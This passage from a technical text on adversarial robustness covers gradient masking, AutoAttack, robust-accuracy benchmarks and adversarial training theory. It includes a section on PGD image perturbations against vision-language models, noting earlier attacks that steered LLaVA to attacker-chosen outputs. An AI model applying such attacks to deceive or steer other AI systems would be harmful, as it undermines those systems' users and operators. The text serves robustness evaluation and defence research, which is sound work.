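For shattered gradients, the attacker runs the real network forwards, including the rounding, and approximates the rounding only when computing derivatives. If the preprocessing step h changes the image little, so that h(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat its derivative as 1. The gradient of f(h(x)) is then approximately the gradient of f at h(x). Each step is slightly wrong, but the attack still succeeds over many steps.

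Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the budgets the original papers had set. One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried and called an attack on all the random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by averaging the gradient over random choices.

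Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a list of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. The new attack lowered this to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' network, which uses adversarial training without the encoding, kept 47%. Adding the encoding made the network less robust because the encoding weakened the attack used in training.

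Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one.
- An attack without access to the gradient succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't fool the network on every image.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

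Each sign means that the gradient attack has missed perturbations it could have used. But a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of these signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises treating the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise to the network.

### How the attack's settings inflate robustness

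An attack can also fail because of its settings, often because it takes too few steps. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, seven steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 50.0%, and 20 steps reduced it to 45.8%. A poor step size also weakens an attack, a problem that APGD largely avoids.

The choice of loss can matter more. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change any label, but it raises a margin from 2 to 200. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, times the gradient of the score. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero. A sign step normally doesn't depend on the gradient's scale, but the sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves the input unchanged.

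Croce and Hein designed a loss that avoids this problem, the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR). If z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ are the three largest logits, then

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

The numerator of the DLR is the margin. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, where the first class is correct, the DLR is −2/4 = −0.5, and it stays at −0.5 if we multiply all the logits by 100 or add a constant to them. The DLR is positive only when the model predicts the wrong class.

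On the 43 networks that Croce and Hein used to compare APGD with ordinary PGD, replacing the cross-entropy loss with the DLR loss lowered average accuracy under APGD by 5.5 percentage points, to 48.5%. APGD's automatic step size lowered accuracy by much less.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's *AutoAttack* is a standard test that combines four attacks and has no settings for the user to tune. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four.

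| Attack | Method | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 100 steps that raise the usual loss | A badly chosen step size |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels | Large logits, and a direction that suits no single wrong label |
| Targeted FAB | A search for the smallest perturbation that produces each of nine wrong labels | Failures of attacks that maximise a loss within a fixed budget |
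| Square Attack | Random changes to square patches, keeping those that help, with up to 5,000 queries | A useless gradient |

Targeting each wrong label separately can lower accuracy much further than an untargeted attack, because different wrong labels need different perturbations, as they do for a linear classifier. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 48.4% under untargeted APGD with the DLR loss and 35.9% under the targeted version.

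Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published defences. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported for 48 of the networks, and within 0.03 percentage points of the reported figure for the other. It was more than 10 points lower for 13 networks and more than 30 points lower for eight. It was also lower than reported in all nine tests of defences with random components, in one case 9.9% instead of 47.6%.

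A defence by Pang and colleagues, which replaces the usual cross-entropy training loss, shows why one attack isn't enough to measure robustness. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had no adversarial training and a reported robust accuracy of 31.4% at a perturbation size of 8/255. Under APGD with cross-entropy, its accuracy was 89.48%, which would be far above today's record if it were the true robust accuracy. Its accuracy was 35.82% under Square Attack and 0.00% under either targeted APGD or targeted FAB.

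The four attacks also test Mądry and colleagues' conjecture. Their released CIFAR-10 network had a reported accuracy of 47.04%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 44.04%. The three gradient-based attacks each lowered it to between 44.28% and 44.75%, and this similarity fits the conjecture. On MNIST, however, Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient-based attack on all nine networks. It lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.56%, while both versions of APGD lowered it to 90.57%. This doesn't refute the conjecture, which covers only first-order attacks, but it shows that a network that resists first-order attacks can still be weaker against others.

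AutoAttack itself gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Another defence in the comparison uses a discontinuous function inside the network, which makes gradients unreliable. AutoAttack lowered the defence's accuracy from a reported 52.4% to 18.5%, mostly through Square Attack. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten runs, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%.

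Developers may also tune new defences to a fixed test, so Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit results from *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker designs for a particular defence after studying it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, an attack with a different derivation, matches AutoAttack's performance on leading CIFAR-10 networks. This is some reassurance, but both attacks could miss the same perturbations.

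### Results on image classifiers

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported about 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A late-2020 copy of the RobustBench leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists 65.87% as the best result. The current best is 75.28%, from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modified an adversarially trained network. Bunzel still ranked it first in July 2026. The modified network labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, so AutoAttack has found perturbations that make it mislabel about a fifth of those images.

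On ImageNet, where the usual budget is only 4/255, Amini and colleagues reported a record robust accuracy of 62.12% in 2024. The 30 ImageNet networks in Bunzel's review average 46.69%.

Amini and colleagues' method adds operations that suppress small variations in a network's internal features around their averages. It beat the previous records by 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet. Suppressing these variations could also make gradients less informative, so it is particularly important to check the improvements with adaptive attacks.

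### A test of vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, and researchers often test them with weaker attacks than they use on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran PGD on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. They used 500 questions from the standard VQA v2 collection and ran 5 to 30 steps, depending on the budget. The table shows the share of correct answers.

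| ℓ∞ budget | LLaVA | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The table doesn't support Fox and colleagues' conclusion that Llama is the more robust of the two models at large budgets, which they base on its smaller drop in accuracy. Every perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 128/255, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, yet Llama's measured accuracy rises from 33.0% to 37.4%. Its accuracy without an attack was the same in both runs, so a different choice of questions probably doesn't explain the rise. PGD must have missed some successful perturbations at the larger budget.

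LLaVA's result at 255/255 is also suspicious. At that budget the attacker can replace the picture with any other, yet LLaVA still answered half of the questions correctly. A model can guess some answers without the picture, and the scoring was lenient, since it accepted any answer that contained a reference answer or formed part of one. But a strong attack with full control of the picture should still lower accuracy much further.

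The attack may have been weak partly because Fox and colleagues ran both models in 16-bit arithmetic, which rounds small gradients to zero much sooner than 32-bit arithmetic does. They also cite earlier PGD attacks that made a version of LLaVA produce the attacker's chosen outputs more than 80% of the time. Separately, Llama scored low even before the attack. Its developer, Meta, reports 75.2% on the full dataset, and Fox and colleagues suspect that their prompts or image processing caused the difference. Their experiment shows that small perturbations can harm both models, but not which model is more robust.

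### What the path of an attack reveals

PGD also produces a record of how the loss changes at each step. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* tested whether this record reveals more than the final accuracy, in a small study with one small network design, PGD as the only attack, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 grey pictures of clothing. Two of its networks had adversarial training, one at ε = 0.1 and the other at ε = 0.2.

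| Training budget | Accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1 | Accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| 0.2 | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The average loss rose similarly on both networks, ending at 0.388 on one and 0.440 on the other. The paper concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, because the networks' accuracies differ by 60 points at ε = 0.2. But the curves are for ε = 0.1, where the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves are unsurprising.

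At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The second network was still slightly more robust, even at ε = 0.1, so robustness doesn't require the gradient to keep a steady direction. Accuracy at one budget is also a poor guide to accuracy at another. The two networks are almost equally accurate at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.2 one of them misclassifies more than 90% of the images.

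### Changes outside the ℓ∞ ball

Robustness under ℓ∞ guarantees little under other norms. Even if a model resisted every ℓ∞ perturbation of size up to 8/255, this would guarantee robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations only up to the same size, about 0.031. The CIFAR-10 budgets are far larger, at 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

A model can be robust to perturbations its guarantee doesn't cover. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it kept fairly good accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 4.5, enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white. That accuracy is only an upper bound on how the network would do against the strongest attack within the same budget. Athalye and colleagues caution that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other measures. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from the ℓ∞ leaderboard under several norms and reports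 an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points.

Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can also take it outside the ball, because black pixels along a sharp edge can turn white, a change about 32 times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. RobustBench has a separate leaderboard for common corruptions, such as blur and noise, but these are standard distortions that no attacker has fitted to the network. In credit data, too, an applicant who moves a debt into a relative's name can change the recorded debt-to-income ratio by far more than the 5% of a standard deviation that Baviskar's attack allowed.

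## Training against the dual-norm term

If the first-order account is right, an attack's damage is ε times a dual norm, so training that shrinks this norm should reduce the damage. Adversarial training tries to do this by using attacked inputs as training examples. For a linear score, the best attack has an exact formula, so we can write down the loss that adversarial training minimises.

### The robust logistic loss

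With two classes, an ℓ∞ attack can lower the margin y(w·x + b) by up to ε‖w‖₁. The logistic loss rises as the margin falls, so the largest loss within the budget is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this loss, but their printed formula puts y outside the whole bracket, which reverses the sign of the ‖w‖₁ term when y = −1.

The formula resembles logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss and pushes the weights down with the same strength λ throughout training. In the robust loss, ε‖w‖₁ is inside the logarithm, so the strength of the push depends on the margin. If m is an example's margin after the attack, that example pushes ‖w‖₁ down with strength ε/(1 + e^m). This is 0.5ε at m = 0, 0.047ε at m = 3 and 0.00005ε at m = 10, so the push fades once the model classifies the example by a large margin. If the model can't reach large margins,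 the push persists and adversarial training makes a poor fit worse.

Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training of maxout networks on MNIST with ε = 0.25. When they instead put an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the error on the training set above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

### The direction that gradient descent reaches

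If some w classifies every training example correctly even under attack, the robust loss has no minimum, because scaling up that w always lowers the loss. During training the weights grow without limit, and the resulting classifier depends on the direction they approach.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, identified this direction for linear scores without a constant term. Under ℓ∞ adversarial training, gradient descent approaches the w of Euclidean length 1 that maximises

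the minimum over i of yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖₁,

which is the smallest margin left after the attack. Ordinary training approaches the same kind of solution with ε = 0. The result holds for any constant step size, whereas an earlier proof needed steps that shrink exponentially with √d.

One of their examples has two inputs of the same class, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and ε = 0.25. Ordinary training approaches the direction (0.89, 0.45), and adversarial training approaches (1, 0). An attacker can reduce the second coordinate of the first input to zero, so giving that coordinate any weight doesn't improve the worst case. The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' example are similar, since their means are half the largest change the attacker can make to each feature.

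Convergence is very slow. The distance to the final direction shrinks as ln(ln t)/ln t, which is still 0.19 after a million steps, and the example with two inputs shows that no faster rate holds in general. The loss needn't fall steadily either. For any sufficiently large number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss is still above a fixed positive value at step T, whatever the constant step size. The slope of ‖w‖₁ jumps when a weight crosses zero, so many small weights keep overshooting. This rules out a general guarantee, but the construction needs about 16T⁴ coordinates, or 1.6 billion for 100 steps, so it doesn't describe typical data.

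### Linear regression and the lasso

In linear regression, the model uses w·x to predict a number y. An attacker with an ℓp budget can move the prediction by up to ε‖w‖_q in either direction, and chooses the direction that increases the existing error. The worst squared error is therefore

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖_q)².

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, used this formula to compare adversarial training with older methods. Averaging it over the data and expanding the square, as Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, do for the ℓ∞ case, gives

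mean squared error + 2ε‖w‖_q × (mean absolute error) + ε²‖w‖_q².

The standard *lasso* method adds λ‖w‖₁ to the mean squared error, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Under an ℓ∞ budget q is 1, so the middle term acts like a lasso penalty with λ equal to 2ε times the mean absolute error. This λ rises and falls with the noise in the data. Ribeiro and colleagues show that one can therefore choose a suitable ε without knowing the noise level, whereas the usual lasso guarantees require knowing it. Xie and Huo show that when only s of the d true weights are nonzero and the data meet a standard condition, adversarial training on n examples gives a squared prediction error of order s·log(d)/n, which is close to the best that any method can achieve.

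In *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) tracked how the weights changed as they increased the budget or the penalty, using records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each. ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso followed almost the same path. ℓ2 adversarial training resembled ridge regression, which penalises ‖w‖₂², except that all its weights dropped to zero at a budget of about 0.3, whereas ridge weights shrink gradually.

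If a model has more weights than training examples, many choices of w usually fit the data exactly. When the attack budget is below a sharp threshold, adversarial training selects the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. The lasso and ridge regression only approach such a fit as their penalties shrink to zero.

A single training example shows why. Let y = 1 and ‖x‖₂ = 1, and let the attacker have an ℓ2 budget. The best w is then a multiple of x, w = ax with a between 0 and 1, and the worst absolute error is

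(1 − a) + εa = 1 − (1 − ε)a.

If ε is below 1, this is smallest at a = 1, which fits the example exactly. Raising ε within that range doesn't change the trained model, which still fits any noise in the training data exactly. If ε is above 1, the minimum is at a = 0. Ridge regression instead gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which changes smoothly with λ.

### Training a network against an attacker

A deep network has no such formula for the worst loss, so training has to search for it. Mądry and colleagues state the task as a *min-max problem*, in which θ stands for the network's parameters:

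minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. For each batch of images, they run PGD and then update θ using the gradient of the loss at the altered images. With the seven PGD steps they used on CIFAR-10, each update takes eight gradient computations instead of one.

This update treats δ as fixed, although the best δ changes with θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this. At the inner maximum, no small permitted change in δ raises the loss to first order, so the change in the best δ doesn't affect the gradient with respect to θ. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but a ReLU network's loss isn't smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum. Even so, the loss on attacked images fell steadily during Mądry and colleagues' training runs.

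The network also has to be large enough. Their smallest MNIST networks learned to classify ordinary digits but gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples with ε = 0.3.

### A penalty on the input gradient

If the budget is small, linearisation gives a formula for networks too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the loss at the original image and the loss at its FGSM version. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced the second loss with its first-order estimate:

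½L + ½(L + ε‖g‖_q) = L + (ε/2)‖g‖_q.

To first order, this form of adversarial training amounts to penalising the dual norm of the input gradient, which is ‖g‖₁ for ℓ∞ attacks and ‖g‖₂ for ℓ2 attacks. Drucker and LeCun had proposed the ‖g‖₂ penalty in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. For a linear score with logistic loss, ‖g‖₁ is ‖w‖₁/(1 + e^margin), so the ‖g‖₁ penalty also shrinks as the margin grows.

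Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10 by training convolutional networks of the same design either on attacked images or with the corresponding gradient penalty, at a range of strengths. For both norms, the two methods produced nearly the same gradient norms, vulnerability and clean accuracy at each strength. Training on seven-step PGD examples also gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. These results support the first-order account at their small test budget, but not necessarily at 8/255.

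### Iterated attacks and operator norms

*Operator norms* extend the dual norm to all of a network's logits at once. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the input gradients of the logits. Its (p, q) operator norm is the largest value of ‖Jv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖_p = 1, which is, to first order, the farthest a perturbation of size 1 can move the logits. With one logit, it is the dual norm of that logit's gradient. With several logits and ℓ∞ for both norms, it is the largest ℓ1 norm of any row.

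When both norms are ℓ2, the *power method* finds the best v by repeatedly multiplying it by J, then by the transpose of J, and rescaling it to length 1. Suppose the first logit changes by 1 for each unit of the first input, and the second logit by 3 for each unit of the second input. The direction (0.96, 0.29) moves the logits by 1.29. One round of the power method turns it to (0.35, 0.94), which moves them by 2.83. A second round gives (0.04, 1.00) and a change of 3.00, which is the maximum to two decimal places.

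*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) proves that PGD training can amount to the same calculation. The theorem has three conditions:

- The whole ball of perturbations lies within one linear piece of the network.
- The attack's step size tends to infinity, so that each new point depends only on the latest gradient.
- The attack maximises the ℓq distance between the logits of the original and altered images, instead of the cross-entropy loss.

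Under these conditions, PGD training is equivalent to penalising the operator norm, as computed by the power method, at each training image. FGSM training and gradient penalties use only one round of the power method, so the direction they find can be far from the worst one. The paper gives this as the reason they protect poorly against iterated attacks.

In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained with an operator-norm penalty were as robust as adversarially trained networks with the same clean accuracy. A penalty on the weight matrices that ignored the data made little difference. For both kinds of robust network, J stayed nearly constant across perturbations within the budget used in training, which suggests that the equivalence approximately holds well beyond a single linear piece.

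However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' one-gradient penalties matched PGD training, probably because their test budget was small. The benefit of further gradients tends to grow with the budget.

### Random noise as a control

Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with random noise suggest that adversarial training doesn't help simply by showing the network more varied images. Their maxout network still had an error rate of 86–90% under FGSM after training on noise, but training on FGSM examples with the same limit on the change to each pixel lowered it to 17.9%.

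Random noise adds no penalty on ‖g‖₁ because its signs cancel on average, so it affects the average loss only through curvature. For a linear score on a 784-pixel digit, with Gaussian weights, ‖w‖₂ = 1 and a margin of 3, raising or lowering each pixel by 0.25 at random increases the expected logistic loss by about 0.001. The strongest attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.25 increases it by 2.6, so training on attacked images penalizes the weights far more than training on noisy ones.

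The 17.9% figure probably makes adversarial training look more effective than it is, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. A network can pass that test through catastrophic overfitting. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network, which resisted much stronger attacks, is better evidence that the method works.

### Lost accuracy and larger gradients on test images

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training, though their MNIST network fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%. In Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST experiments, adversarial training reduced the error rate from 0.94% to 0.84%, and from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% in a larger network. Goodfellow's group used a weaker attack and kept the original images in the training mix, and a mild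 penalty can reduce overfitting.

How much accuracy a model loses on unaltered images depends on how far training shrinks the gradients. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, accuracy began to fall while many adversarial changes were still invisible to people. The drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 has also become smaller since 2017, and the top network on RobustBench labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly.

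Smaller gradients on the training images don't fully carry over to new images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. This may be partly because the penalty fades when a network raises the margins on images it has memorised, which shrinks the loss gradient on those images without making the score itself less sensitive.

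Accuracy on test images kept improving throughout training, but after about 40 epochs the cross-entropy loss on those images began to rise, and vulnerability rose with it. Stopping earlier therefore gave a more robust but slightly less accurate network.

### Protection under other norms

Training against attacks bounded in one norm shrinks the dual norm of the gradient, and the effect on the gradient's other norms depends on how it is spread over the coordinates. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the average ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the gradient were almost exactly proportional, whatever the training method. Penalising either norm reduced both, and the two penalties gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. These results are expected if the derivatives behave like uncorrelated random numbers with equal variance.

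The proportionality can fail in linear models. ℓ∞ training favours a few large weights, as the lasso does, and an ℓ1 attacker needs only one large weight. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that the two kinds of robustness can be mutually exclusive. They used Tsipras and colleagues' data, in which an ℓ∞ budget of 2η reverses all the weak features and an ℓ1 budget of 2 reverses the strong one. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier has an error rate of at least 50%, so none does better than a classifier that always gives the same answer.

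The conflict is milder on real images. Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on whichever of several attacks raised the loss most on each image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this usually lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points compared with training against a single attack. The exception was a network trained on MNIST against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. It seemed robust to gradient attacks, but its accuracy was only 52% when the tests included attacks that don't use gradients.

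They traced this to gradient masking. When networks are trained against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST, their gradients tend to be of little use to attacks in other norms. This casts doubt on the ℓ2 robustness that Mądry and colleagues measured with PGD on their MNIST network. A likely cause of the masking is pixel thresholding. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so a network can resist small ℓ∞ changes by thresholding the pixels, but thresholding, like rounding, gives PGD no useful gradient.

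*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) found that robustness gained by training against elastic deformations, which bend the picture, transferred poorly to other attacks, and that this training sometimes made the network more vulnerable to them. It also suggested that training against ℓ2 attacks may be a better choice than the usual ℓ∞ training.

An attacker can also combine two kinds of change, using part of each budget. For a linear score and two ℓp norms, this doesn't help, because the combined shift in the score is a weighted average of the two separate maximum shifts and can't exceed the larger one. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks behaved the same way. But combining ℓ∞ noise with a small rotation or translation of the image did more damage than either change alone.
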